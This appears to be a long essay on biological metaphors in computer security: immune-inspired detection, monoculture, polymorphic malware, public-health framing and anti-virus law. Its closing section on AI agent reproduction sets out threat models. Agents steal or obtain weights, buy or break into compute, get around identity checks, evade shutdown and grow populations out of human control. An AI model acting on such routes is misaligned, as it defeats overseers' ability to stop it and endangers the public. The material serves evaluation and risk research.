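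Longer strings almost never match exactly, so the researchers counted two strings as matching if they agreed in at least r adjacent positions. With r = 8, two random 32-bit strings match with a probability p of about 0.05. The chance that n detectors all miss a randomly changed string is (1 − p)^n, so 46 detectors miss about 9 per cent of such changes, however much data they protect.

Most of the computation goes into making the detectors. A candidate survives only if it matches none of the s self strings, which has probability (1 − p)^s, where p is the chance that it matches any given one. With eight self strings, about two thirds of candidates survive. With 128, only about one in 700 does, and the researchers needed some 35,000 candidates to get 46 detectors for half a kilobyte of data. The method did better on real programs, which are less random than the theory assumes. Ten detectors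 caught the Timid virus in all 100 trials on a small DOS program. Each machine could also make its own detectors, so a virus that got past one machine's detectors would probably be caught on another.

Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that their method misses deletions, would miss a virus assembled from the program's own segments, and suits data that seldom change. The last limit is the most serious, because people constantly install and update software and edit files on a working computer. A detector can show that a file has changed, but not whether an infection or a routine update changed it. Harm can also come from software that belongs on the machine, as when a mail program runs an attachment that deletes the user's photographs.

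Forrest's group later tried defining self by behaviour. They recorded the short sequences of requests that a program normally makes to the operating system and treated unfamiliar sequences as suspicious. In 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that an attacker could pad an attack with harmless requests until it looked normal. Some microbes also disguise themselves as host tissue, but unlike human attackers, they cannot get a copy of the detector and plan around it.

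IBM's digital immune system instead borrowed the speed of the immune response. When software on a PC suspected a new virus, it sent a sample to a central laboratory. Computers there ran the sample among decoy programs, waited for it to infect them, and worked out a signature and a repair by comparing the infected decoys with clean ones. The laboratory then sent both to that PC and to others. In 1998 IBM handed its antivirus business to Symantec, which took over the project. Central analysis is the part that lasted, even though no body sends its infections to a shared laboratory. Antivirus companies still collect suspicious files from customers' machines. The decoys, however, could catch only programs that copy themselves.

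In *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997) answered complaints about errors by listing imperfect detection among the features worth copying, along with diversity and multiple layers of defence. Biological immune systems also make mistakes, and autoimmune disease is the result. The comparison is fair, but it means accepting that false alarms can be as damaging as infections. In April 2010, for example, an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a core Windows XP file for a virus, causing many PCs to restart repeatedly.

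Immunologists themselves disagreed about whether the immune system works by telling self from nonself. Polly Matzinger argued in 1994 that it responds to signs of damage more than to foreignness, which would help explain why it tolerates food and gut bacteria. Duncan (2022), in *Adopting Immunological Metaphors in Cybersecurity Applications*, defends the analogy more modestly, proposing that immune ideas supplement the older picture of a computer as a castle, whose walls do little once an attacker is inside. The immune system has a decent record as one source of security designs among several, but it was a poor guide to what counts as an attack.

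### Monoculture

A farmer who plants one variety of one crop can lose the whole harvest to one blight. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied this to Microsoft Windows, which made up 94 per cent of the operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002. They argued that spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns, but not against a worm that exploits a flaw they all share. They wanted governments to reduce their dependence on Windows and to treat competition policy as part of security policy.

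The publisher was a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases, though it said the researchers had reached their conclusions independently. Daniel Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security consultancy @stake. According to the digital rights group EDRi, the company said this was because he had published without its approval. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a risk but found the paper and the reporting on it "strangely unsatisfactory".

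Running a mix of operating systems makes a total loss less likely but a partial loss more likely. Suppose each operating system has a 10 per cent chance per year of meeting a worm that disables every machine running it. An organisation with a single system has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. If it divides its machines equally between two systems with unrelated flaws, that chance falls to 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1), but the chance of losing at least half of them rises to 19 per cent. The average loss is 10 per cent either way. Two systems are therefore better for a hospital that can manage with half its computers, but worse for a company guarding secrets that are stored on both kinds of machine, because a spy can then try the flaws of either system.

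The company also has to train staff and install patches for two systems. Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider argued in 2009 that uniform machines are easier to configure correctly, which matters because many attacks exploit configuration mistakes.

Crop disease is a poor guide to what an attacker will do. An attacker can write a worm for several kinds of computer, whereas potato blight does not spread to wheat. The Internet worm of 1988 carried versions of itself for two kinds. Rare software is not safe either. The Witty worm attacked one company's security products and infected about 12,000 machines, nearly all the vulnerable ones, in under an hour. Slammer infected far fewer machines than Windows' market share might suggest, because most Windows users did not have the database program it attacked. An operating system's market share does not measure the population at risk well, because that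 population is the set of machines with a particular flaw.

Geer's best reply is that Microsoft itself adopted diversity. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble the layout of code in memory, and that Geer claimed "total vindication". An attack often depends on where a piece of code sits in memory. If that location differs between machines, an attack written for one will usually only crash the program on another. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley had proposed this kind of random variation in 1997, modelled on biological diversity.

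The technique gives some of the benefit of diversity without requiring anyone to learn a second operating system. But it doesn't protect against a stolen password, and it needs enough randomness to work. Hovav Shacham and colleagues showed in 2004 that when only 16 bits of an address were random, an attacker could find the right address by trial and error in under four minutes on average.

A sceptic might say this did not fully vindicate Geer, since his real target was Microsoft's market share, which scrambling did not change. But his worry about shared software still looks justified. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, with no attacker involved.

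### Mutation

Influenza gets past last year's antibodies because its proteins change. Li and Knickerbocker, in *Functional Similarities between Computer Worms and Biological Pathogens*, compare this to polymorphic worms, whose copies look different but do the same job. The comparison suggests that defenders should collect the strains in circulation and keep their defenses up to date, as flu laboratories do with vaccines.

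Virus authors developed polymorphism in stages. Encrypting each copy with a new key removed the fixed signature, but the virus still needed a short piece of readable code to decrypt itself, and scanners searched for that. In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote the 1260 virus, which also varied the decryption code by shuffling its instructions and adding useless ones. Soon afterwards a Bulgarian author known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a module that others could attach to their own viruses.

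Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine had little in common with biological mutation. Most random changes to a working program break it, but Dark Avenger allowed only changes that kept the decryption code working. The engine could therefore produce a huge number of variants, almost all of which worked.

That design also helped defenders, because a virus has to decrypt its body before the body can run, however it disguises itself. Antivirus companies therefore built emulators, which run a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, let it decrypt itself and then search for known virus code. One such method could handle any number of variants, which no flu vaccine can do. Virus authors then studied the emulators. Some wrote viruses that checked whether they were running in a simulation, and others wrote viruses that changed their own bodies as well as their decryption code.

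An author can also test a new computer virus against every scanner on the market before releasing it, whereas influenza cannot adapt to next winter's vaccine before encountering it. By 2007 the Storm botnet's operators were repackaging their malware on their own servers roughly every half hour. Defenders could collect the repackaged copies but could no longer analyze the program that produced them, because it never left those servers.

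Li and Knickerbocker would accept much of this. They warn that close comparisons between the physical mechanisms of infection "are bound to fail", and note that an author can send a worm new code after its release to defeat a signature. They defend a similarity of function, which holds because a changed appearance makes an old defence less useful in both biology and computing. But this similarity offers little help in predicting the next change, which depends on what the worm's author knows about the defences.

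### The beneficial virus

Some live vaccines contain a weakened virus that can spread from a vaccinated person to others and protect them too. By analogy, a computer virus might also do good by spreading. Cohen had already sketched a virus that compressed files with the user's permission. In the early 1990s he argued that self-copying programs could take over routine maintenance on large numbers of machines, and he offered a $1,000 prize for a useful one.

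Vesselin Bontchev, an antivirus researcher then at the University of Hamburg, collected twelve objections to beneficial viruses in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994). Several are technical. Nobody can reliably recall a virus after release, so its bugs spread too. The copies use up memory and time, and scanners cannot easily tell good viruses from bad ones. Others are legal or ethical, such as that a virus changes people's programs without their consent. The hardest objection for Cohen to answer was that an ordinary program can do anything useful that a virus can. For example, a compression tool works without attaching itself to other files.

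The Welchia worm tested several of these objections. It appeared on 18 August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows. Welchia broke in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Its author had set it to delete itself in 2004.

Welchia searched for new machines by sending out large numbers of test signals, which clogged networks that Blaster had not affected. It congested the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps and disrupted check-in at Air Canada. It downloaded the patch for only some language versions of Windows, so it could break into machines running other versions without repairing them. Administrators had to remove it like any other worm, and Microsoft's ordinary update service was already offering the same patch.

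Cohen's defenders can fairly reply that Welchia had nobody's permission and was not what he had proposed. Permission deals with the ethical objection but does less for the technical ones, as engineers at Xerox discovered when their authorised worm crashed 100 computers overnight. Bontchev himself thought an acceptable design was possible if the program entered a machine only when that machine requested it, and carried a digital signature to prove its origin. Automatic updates now work similarly. A computer requests a patch and checks its signature, so the patch does not need to copy itself.

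### Hygiene and public health

In October 2010 Scott Charney, a vice-president at Microsoft, proposed a "global collective defense" of the Internet modelled on public health. He was worried about botnets, networks of compromised computers that criminals control remotely. He argued that the owner of an unprotected PC puts others at risk, just as a person who skips vaccination does. According to TechSpot, he suggested in his paper that a computer could present a "health certificate" to show that it had security software and the latest patches. He preferred voluntary action and market pressure, with governments stepping in if those failed.

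Earlier that year Charney had also suggested that Internet providers might scan their customers' machines and quarantine the infected ones. He dropped the idea in a speech in February 2011, published as *Scott Charney* (2011), because people might not want their computers scanned and the plan put a heavy burden on providers. Quarantine could also be dangerous, and he gave the example of a man having a heart attack who tries to call for help over the Internet and learns that he must first install four patches and restart.

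Under the revised plan, users would decide whether to show a certificate, and a bank might cap transactions at $2,000 for those who refused. Charney also pointed out the main weakness of his comparison, which is that diseases mutate but "they're not malicious". Malware, unlike a disease, may be able to forge a certificate, and Charney acknowledged that designers would have to prevent this.

Charney used second-hand smoke to justify placing demands on users. People may risk their own lungs but not their neighbours', so they may risk their own files but not everyone else's. But smokers know they are smoking, while most people whose PCs belong to a botnet don't know it and did not write the flawed software that let the intruder in. Charney (2012), in *Collective Defense*, put part of the blame on consumers who ignore guidance or download programs from unknown sources.

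Critics object to this shift. The magazine Real Life argues that ILOVEYOU, a virus that spread in 2000 through an email attachment, fitted a morality of personal responsibility because only people who broke the rules and opened the attachment caught it. *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security* (Betz and Stevens, 2013) argues that careless biological analogies can hide the political conflicts that lead people to write viruses.

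Discussing computer security as "hygiene" focuses on the organisations that failed to protect themselves, and can leave out the others who made an attack possible. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including many in hospitals. The US National Security Agency had found the Windows flaw and kept it secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's attack code and published it, and hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used it. Microsoft had issued a patch, and the advice to install it was good, but many organisations had not done so.

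Medical language can also make untested advice sound authoritative. Users heard for years that good hygiene meant changing their passwords regularly. In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina found that someone who knew an old password could work out its replacement within seconds for 41 per cent of the passwords they studied. The US standards agency NIST advised against routine changes in 2017.

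Defenders of the public health analogy have a good case, however, when they look beyond hygiene. Cities reduced cholera largely by building sewers and cleaning the water supply. Similarly, the CyberGreen Institute, a non-profit organisation, scans the Internet for badly configured servers that attackers could use to magnify an attack. It publishes the results by country so that operators and governments will fix the servers, and it asks nothing of ordinary users. The approach still leaves out deterring attackers, because public health has no need to deter the mosquitoes that spread disease.

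What would replace the health metaphor also matters. Betz and Stevens see an advantage in biological language because it does not come from the military, whereas talk of war narrows the search for solutions. Josephine Wolff, who wrote the thesis *Classes of defense for computer systems*, compared the metaphors of burglary, war and health in 2014. She thought it "far too late" to restrain such language, but suspected that the most productive ways of discussing security might be those that resist metaphor.

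### Malware that does not spread by itself

In December 1989 somebody mailed out about 20,000 diskettes that supposedly held information about AIDS. The program on them counted how often the computer restarted. After about 90 restarts it hid the user's folders, scrambled the file names and displayed a demand for $189. It was a Trojan horse, a program disguised as something useful, and it could not copy itself. Epidemic models don't apply to it, because the number of victims depended on how many diskettes the sender mailed. IBM's decoy programs, which detected viruses by becoming infected, would have missed it.

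Much of the malware that came later resembled the AIDS diskette more than a virus. Symantec reported that Trojans made up 71 per cent of the volume of its 50 most common malware samples in the second half of 2007. In a humorous column for ;login: (2011), Robert Ferrell, who trained as a biologist, argued that most malware is closer to toxic bacteria. A biological virus carries little besides the instructions for copying itself, and most of the damage it does is a by-product of that copying, whereas the harm from malware usually comes from a payload it carries.

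Some of the costliest crimes need no malware. Americans and others reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet crime centre for 2024. Investment fraud accounted for about $6.6 billion, and another $2.8 billion went to criminals who posed as a supplier or boss by email and asked for payment. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, accounted for $12 million. That figure leaves out lost business and the many victims who never report, so the true gap between ransomware and these frauds is smaller.

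It is harder to show that the virus metaphor caused anyone to neglect these threats. Antivirus companies added Trojans to their scanners early on, and worms such as Code Red and Slammer disrupted whole networks. Geer and colleagues cited an estimate that malware did up to $107 billion of damage in 2003, almost $30 billion of it through the SoBig worm. Such estimates depend heavily on the value assigned to lost working time, but they help explain why spreading code got so much attention, whatever people called it.

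There is better evidence about individual users. For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010), Rick Wash interviewed 33 people about security on their home computers. Many used "virus" for all kinds of malicious software. Some believed they could catch one only by deliberately opening or downloading something, so they thought being careful was enough protection. Others expected a virus to cause visible trouble. Neither group had much reason to look for a botnet program, which can arrive through a flaw in the web browser and works best when the owner notices nothing. With so few interviews, Wash could not say how common these beliefs were or whether the word "virus" had produced them.

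## Did laws against viruses and worms depend on self-replication?

Very few statutes of the period made self-copying the crime, even though the word "virus" draws attention to it. Legislators who wanted to punish people for releasing viruses could forbid a way of working, such as self-copying, which is a mechanism-based rule. They could also write an effect-based rule, which forbids a result, such as damage or unauthorised access, however the offender brings it about.

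### The Morris case

Robert Tappan Morris's worm clogged the Internet in November 1988. Federal prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as amended in 1986, with an offence whose definition did not include copying. They had to prove that he intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer" without authorisation, that he thereby damaged information or prevented its authorised use, and that this caused losses of at least $1,000 within a year. Federal interest computers included those used by the government or a bank, and any computer involved in a crime that spanned two or more states.

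Before Morris's trial, it was unclear whether the Act would apply. The GAO pointed out in June 1989 that Congress had not defined "access", so a virus that arrived by email, a nominally authorised route, might not count as unauthorised access. It was also unclear whether a virus that only slowed a computer down prevented authorised use. A jury still convicted Morris in 1990, and he appealed.

In *United States v. Morris* (1991), one of Morris's two arguments to the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit was that the word "intentionally" in the 1986 statute applied to the damage as well as to the access. He said he had meant to enter other people's computers but not to stop anyone using them, and he had programmed the worm to reinfect a machine only one time in seven. His reading had some support, because a House committee had described the offence as a "malicious damage" felony. But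 the judges noted that Congress had written "knowingly" twice in the 1984 version, once before the access and once before the damage, and "intentionally" only once in 1986, before the access. They concluded that prosecutors did not have to prove Morris intended the damage.

Morris's other argument was that he had at most exceeded his authorised access, which this part of the Act did not punish. He had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and through them he could send mail to other machines and look up their users with the *finger* program. The judges replied that he had not used the mail and *finger* programs for anything like their intended purpose, and that the worm also guessed passwords. They added that permission to use one computer did not protect him when he entered another, citing an example from the Senate's report on the Act in which a Labor Department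 employee uses the department's computers to break into the FBI's. The court upheld his conviction, for which he had been sentenced to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The judges explained "worm" and "virus" only in a footnote, as part of "the colorful argot of computers". The footnote wrongly defines a virus as a program that attaches itself to the operating system, but nothing depended on it. Self-replication did matter as evidence. The trial judge accepted that Morris might only have exceeded his authority when he first inserted the worm, but noted that he had designed it to spread to computers where he had no account. Copying also increased the losses, which ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. But someone who broke into the same computers by hand and did the same damage would have been guilty by the same reasoning.

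A later case, *United States v. Sablan* (1996), supports this. The legal scholar Orin Kerr (2003) cites it as another prosecution in which the defendant disputed the intent to cause damage. After losing her job at a bank in Guam, Sablan logged in with an old password and altered the bank's files. She released no worm, but the Ninth Circuit followed *Morris* and rejected her argument too. The judges in *Morris* reached their rule by comparing two versions of a statute, and it applies equally to an intruder who causes damage by accident. It also happens to suit self-replicating programs well, because their writers lose control of them after release and can do far more damage than they intended.

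### How Congress dropped the word "virus"

By the time of the appeal, members of Congress had been trying for more than two years to pass a law against viruses by name. A month after the worm, Don Alvarez (1988) posted to a virus mailing list the text of the *Computer Virus Eradication Act of 1988*, a bill by Representatives Wally Herger and Robert Carr. A new version, H.R. 55, followed in January 1989 with 32 sponsors.

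The disease metaphor was prominent at the May hearing on viruses held by the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Technology and the Law (1989). Its chairman, Patrick Leahy, wanted the FBI to have the resources to "fight this plague". The FBI's director, William Sessions, testified that no statute specifically addressed viruses and that the FBI had so far conducted only two criminal investigations of them. But when Leahy explained why releasing a destructive program was wrong, he turned from disease to property and compared it to trespassing, breaking into a house and stealing an apple.

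Sessions also said the FBI defined a virus as a program hidden from the user that can infect other systems by recreating itself *or* by causing some specific action in predetermined circumstances. The second part would cover a logic bomb, a program that waits for a date or event and then does something such as erasing files, without copying itself. Even the officials who asked for a law against viruses did not limit the word to programs that replicate.

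H.R. 55 was just as broad. It had "virus" in its title, but the offence was to insert "information or commands" into a program or computer, knowing that they might cause loss, expense or a risk to health or welfare, and to pass the result to someone who was unaware of them. Malone and Levary (1994), in *Computer Viruses: Legal Aspects*, concluded that it would have covered Trojan horses, logic bombs and worms as well as viruses. They were more worried that prosecutors would have had to prove both the insertion and the distribution, because the bill joined them with "and", so someone who found another person's virus and deliberately spread it might go free. H.R. 55 did not pass, and neither did a competing bill, H.R. 287, which would have punished "sabotage" of a computer without defining the term.

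*It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated* (1994), a law review note, explained that self-replication did cause one difficulty for the 1986 Act. The Act punished people who accessed computers. Morris's worm broke into machines by itself, so the court could treat each entry as his. An ordinary PC virus relied on other people to carry it to computers they were allowed to use, so its author had arguably accessed only the first computer, and perhaps not even that one.

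Congress solved this problem by changing the forbidden act from access to transmission. The Senate had been considering such amendments since April 1990, under the name of computer abuse, and they became law as part of the *Violent Crime Control and Law Enforcement Act of 1994*. The *Computer Crime Provision of the Crime Bill* (1994) made it a crime to knowingly cause "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" if the sender intended to damage a computer or deny people the use of it, or recklessly disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of such harm. The intentional offence was the more serious, while the reckless one carried up to a year in prison. For both offences, the harmful part of the transmission had to arrive without the authorisation of those responsible for the receiving computer, and it had to cause at least $1,000 of loss or potentially affect someone's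 medical care.

A virus, a Trojan horse and a single destructive command can all satisfy this wording. In 1996 Congress shortened the main offence so that it applied to anyone who knowingly causes a transmission and, as a result, "intentionally causes damage without authorization". It defined damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. People still described the law in terms of viruses, its best-known target. The Senate Judiciary Committee, for example, summarised the 1994 version as prohibiting the transmission of "harmful computer viruses".

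The difference between that summary and the text mattered in *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006). Jacob Citrin had decided to leave his employer and start his own business. Before he returned the company's laptop, he loaded a program onto it that permanently erased its files. The program did not copy itself, so a statute that required self-replication would have given his employer no claim. The Seventh Circuit held that loading the program could count as transmission, even if he had installed it from a disk rather than over a network.

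### State laws that named viruses

The GAO counted 48 states with computer crime laws in 1989. Most of these laws did not mention viruses. Massachusetts and a few other states extended the legal meaning of "property" to electronic data so that prosecutors could use existing theft laws. *It's Virus Season Again* observed that this approach may work against a program that destroys data but not against one that only displays messages or plays a tune. The note listed six states with provisions specifically against malicious programs, including California, Minnesota and Texas.

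*CA Penal Code § 502* (2024) uses a biological-sounding term, "computer contaminant", but does not require self-replication. The definition covers any set of instructions designed to "modify, damage, destroy, record, or transmit information" without the intent or permission of the information's owner. It lists viruses and worms that are "self-replicating or self-propagating" as examples, introduced by the phrase "include, but are not limited to". To fit that description, the viruses and worms must also be designed to do something besides copy themselves, such as consume computer resources or destroy data.

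A person commits the California offence by knowingly introducing a contaminant into a computer. Prosecutors need not prove that the person gained unauthorised access or caused any damage. The definition covers much more than the viruses that prompted it. It includes programs designed to record information without permission, such as one that secretly records what someone types. When the state's legislators turned to ransomware, the summary of *Senate Bill No. 1137* (2016) began with the existing contaminant offence, although ransomware does not have to spread by itself. The metaphor makes part of the definition vague, because it refers to instructions designed to "contaminate" other programs and the statute does not define that verb.

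Minnesota's lawmakers defined a "destructive computer program" mainly by its results, such as degrading a computer's performance or altering data without authorisation. They also included programs that produce another destructive program, such as self-replicating programs, so a program can count as destructive merely because it copies itself. But distributing such a program is an offence only if the distributor intends damage, so someone who wrote a harmless copying program would not be guilty.

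Of the three definitions, Texas's depends most on how the program works. Its penal code describes a computer virus as an unwanted program built to replicate itself, or to affect other files by attaching copies of itself to them. The code lists introducing a virus as a form of "harm", alongside erasing data and interrupting services. A person who enters a computer without the owner's consent in order to plant a virus therefore intends harm by definition, whatever the virus does afterwards.

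### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 did not use the word "virus". Section 1 made unauthorised access an offence. Section 3 made it an offence to modify a computer's contents without authorisation, intending to impair the computer, hinder access to its data or make the data unreliable. Adding a program counted as a modification, so a virus modified every computer it infected.

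Because a virus writer cannot know where the virus will go, the drafters did not require the intent to concern any particular computer, program or kind of modification. This suited self-replicating programs, but it also suited other cases, such as mailing Trojan horses to thousands of strangers, where the sender does not know whose computer will run them.

The prosecution of Christopher Pile tested the Act. Pile, a programmer who called himself the Black Baron, wrote two viruses, Pathogen and Queeg, and SMEG, a tool for virus authors similar to Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine. In 1995 he pleaded guilty to five charges of unauthorised access, five of unauthorised modification and one of inciting others to spread viruses, and was sentenced to 18 months in prison. For ten of the eleven charges, prosecutors needed only to show what had happened to particular computers, not that his programs copied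 themselves.

The incitement charge shows that an effect-based law is hard to apply to people who publish tools for making viruses, since they may never touch a victim's computer. *It's Virus Season Again* had complained that even the American states with virus laws could not prosecute the makers of such tools. In 2006 Parliament made it an offence to make or supply articles for use in computer crimes. It also replaced "modification" with any unauthorised act done with intent to impair a computer, or with recklessness about doing so. Lawyers had doubted whether the old wording covered an attacker who floods a computer with messages, and such an attacker may not use a self-replicating program.

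### ILOVEYOU and the Budapest Convention

On 4 May 2000, people around the world began to receive an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" and an attached worm disguised as a love letter. When a Windows user opened the attachment, the worm sent itself to the addresses in the user's address book, overwrote files and tried to download a program that stole passwords. Investigators traced it to Manila and to Onel de Guzman, a former computing student whose college had rejected his thesis proposal for a password-stealing program.

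The Philippines had no law against what de Guzman was suspected of doing. Prosecutors tried charges of theft and malicious mischief, as well as a 1998 statute on "access devices" that legislators had written mainly for credit card fraud. The GAO had foreseen a similar obstacle in the United States, where lawyers had suggested using a credit card fraud statute against virus authors who used false passwords. In August 2000 the Philippine Department of Justice dropped the case because the access device law did not apply and the evidence did not support the other charges. The country had enacted a law against hacking in June, but could not apply it to what had happened in May. The United States could not expect to extradite him either, since extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries. De Guzman admitted writing the worm in an interview published in 2020.

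An ordinary offence of unauthorised access or damage to data would have been enough in the Philippines, as it had been for Morris, without a specific law against viruses. The law of June 2000 does mention "the introduction of computer viruses and the like", but only where data are corrupted, destroyed, altered, stolen or lost as a result.

Self-replication did make the gap more serious. A person in Manila could release one program and harm people in dozens of countries within a day, so a gap in one country's law became a problem for all of them. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001, was meant to close such gaps by having countries adopt similar offences. Article 4 requires them to outlaw damaging, deleting or altering data without right, and Article 5 does the same for seriously hindering a computer system.

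Article 6 covers people who make, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing the Convention's offences, if they intend somebody to use it for that purpose. The official commentary gives virus programs as an example, but the article applies equally to a password cracker. It exempts people who make such tools for authorised testing or to protect a system, so a researcher can write a worm in a laboratory. Countries may opt out of most of Article 6, but not the part on selling or distributing stolen passwords and access codes.

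### Three programs compared

Three imaginary programs, all released without permission, illustrate the differences between the laws. The first is a worm that enters other people's computers, leaves a small copy of itself on each and does nothing else. The second is a Trojan horse that its author emails to strangers as a game, and that erases their files but cannot copy itself. The third is a worm that both spreads and erases files. The third would be an offence under every law in the table, provided that the losses reach $1,000 where the law sets that minimum, but the other two would not.

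| Law | Harmless worm | Destructive Trojan horse |
|---|---|---|
| US federal offence, 1986 | Guilty only if the cost of dealing with it reaches $1,000 | Doubtful, because the sender may not have "accessed" the victim's computer |
| US federal offence, 1994 | Not guilty unless the author intended or recklessly risked damage | Guilty if the loss reaches $1,000 |
| California | Probably guilty, because it modifies or transmits information without permission | Guilty |
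| Minnesota | Not guilty without intent to damage, though the program counts as destructive | Guilty |
| Texas | Guilty, because planting a virus counts as harm | Guilty, because erasing data also counts as harm |
| UK, section 3 as passed in 1990 | Not guilty without intent to impair, though breaking in is an offence under section 1 | Guilty |

Whether a law names self-replication makes a clear difference only for harmless worms, and mainly in Texas. None of these laws forbids copying in itself. The engineers at Xerox had their employer's permission for their worms, and the compression virus Cohen imagined prompted the user before it did anything. Neither would be a contaminant in California, because the definition there requires a lack of permission, and the Texas definition covers only "unwanted" programs.

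There is a reasonable case for a rule based on self-replication itself. A programmer may wrongly judge a program harmless, as Morris did when he thought his worm would go unnoticed. By the time prosecutors can prove damage, a self-replicating program may be on thousands of machines. Intent is also hard to prove, as Malone and Levary stressed, whereas an expert can show a jury that a program copies itself. The federal offence of recklessness addresses much of this concern, since a person who releases a self-replicating program onto a public network can hardly claim not to have known that it might get out of control. But the offence still requires some actual loss or a risk to medical care.

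The virus metaphor mainly helped to get legislators' attention. Bills and hearings took their titles from it, and it made a technical subject sound urgent. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the worm itself, which had disrupted universities and military sites and would probably have led to hearings under any name. Legislators mostly defined the offences by permission, damage and intent, which courts already knew how to apply.

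California's penalties are the best evidence that the biological metaphor influenced the substance of the law. For a first offence that causes no injury, unauthorised access carries a fine of up to $1,000, while introducing a contaminant can bring a year in jail. Governments treat dangerous microbes similarly, prohibiting their release even if nobody falls ill. But the penalty is the same for a Trojan horse that doesn't replicate, so the legislators evidently cared more about what a program was designed to do than about whether it could multiply.

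## What would it mean for an AI agent to reproduce?

An investigator who suspects that a worm has spread can compare files on two machines to see whether one is a copy of the other. It is harder to say what counts as a copy of an AI agent, because an agent consists of a model's weights, a scaffold and a memory of its work so far, which may be on different companies' computers. People who warn that agents could reproduce do not always mean the same part, and who could stop an agent depends largely on which part it has to copy.

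### METR's threat model

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave the idea its standard form. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called it "autonomous replication and adaptation". By their definition, an AI system has this ability to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or crime
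- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself
- recognise that a strategy is failing and switch to another

"Adaptation" sounds biological, but here it means that a single agent changes its plans or its own software. Nothing has to evolve.

METR was concerned partly because replication would make a model's potential harm harder to estimate. A company testing a model can make some estimate because it knows roughly how many copies will run and for how long. Once copies spread outside human control, an evaluator has to consider what "thousands or millions" of them could do over years. They might build better scaffolds for themselves, or run ransomware and blackmail on a larger scale than any criminal gang has the people to manage. The agents METR built from 2023 models were far from capable of this.

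The definition does not require an agent to steal its own weights. Someone else might leak or steal them, and the agent would then have them anyway. A thief could also train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer never saw.

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) defines agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, according to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Evading shutdown, which was not on the 2023 list, belongs in the definition because copies that somebody can easily switch off will not become a lasting population.

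Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, worked out the conditions in more detail for a set of tests in 2025. The institute's *RepliBench* starts from successful replication and works backward to what an agent would need to achieve it.

An agent first needs the weights of its model. If the model is closed, the agent would have to get them past the developer's security, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Next, the agent needs money or computing power. Cloud companies and banks often ask customers to prove who they are, and every model in the 2025 tests failed to fake an identity card and matching photograph. The agent must then install itself on a new machine, and the copy must be able to do the same. Finally, it must keep its access to that machine and stay out of human control for long periods.

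The institute treats all of these abilities as necessary. A model that lacks one probably can't replicate in the wild, and a model that passes each test separately might still fail to do everything in sequence. But an agent could get around some of the obstacles by breaking into a machine instead of renting one, or by having a human accomplice pass the identity check.

### How large could a population become?

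METR's researchers wrote of "thousands or millions" of copies in 2023 without forecasting either number, but computing prices give some idea of what each would cost. Air and colleagues put the rent for hardware that can run their smaller models at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year for a copy that runs continuously. A thousand copies would cost $9 million to $18 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the $2.8 billion that criminals took by email impersonation in the FBI's figures for 2024. A million copies would cost $9 billion to $18 billion a year, about as much as all the losses in those figures.

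An agent that is good at fraud could therefore probably afford thousands of copies. For millions, it would need a very large income, stolen machines or much cheaper hardware. The estimate could be too high or too low, because one machine can serve several agents at once but a more capable model needs more hardware. The larger model that Air and colleagues tested costs $5 to $8 an hour to run.

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that growth depends on whether an agent can keep earning at least as much as it costs to run a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. If a GPU costs $1 an hour, an agent that earns more than that can spend the surplus on further copies. The number of copies then grows exponentially, though Segerie expected this growth to level off eventually.

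How fast the number of copies grows depends on their profit margin and how soon the money arrives. Suppose copies earn $1.10 for each dollar of computing, receive it a month later and spend all of it on more computing. The population then grows by 10 per cent a month and doubles in just over seven months. The Slammer worm doubled in 8.5 seconds, partly because it ran on its victims' machines and paid for nothing. Viruses did not pay for computing either, so the epidemic models of the 1990s had no term for its cost.

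Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, give the condition a more general form that also covers theft. Let N be the number of agents and q the chance that an agent's attempt to add others succeeds. A success adds κ agents on average, an attempt takes time τ, and in that time a fraction μ of the existing agents drop out because they run out of money, lose access or get caught. Then

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

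This equation has the same form as the early part of the epidemic equation, with κq replacing the infection rate and μ replacing the cure rate. If each success adds two agents on average and 40 per cent of agents drop out in each period, the population grows only when more than 20 per cent of attempts succeed (0.4/2). This threshold doesn't depend on the number of agents at the start.

It does make a difference if the agents work together. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a larger group can search more ways into a system, so its chance of success rises with N:

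p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

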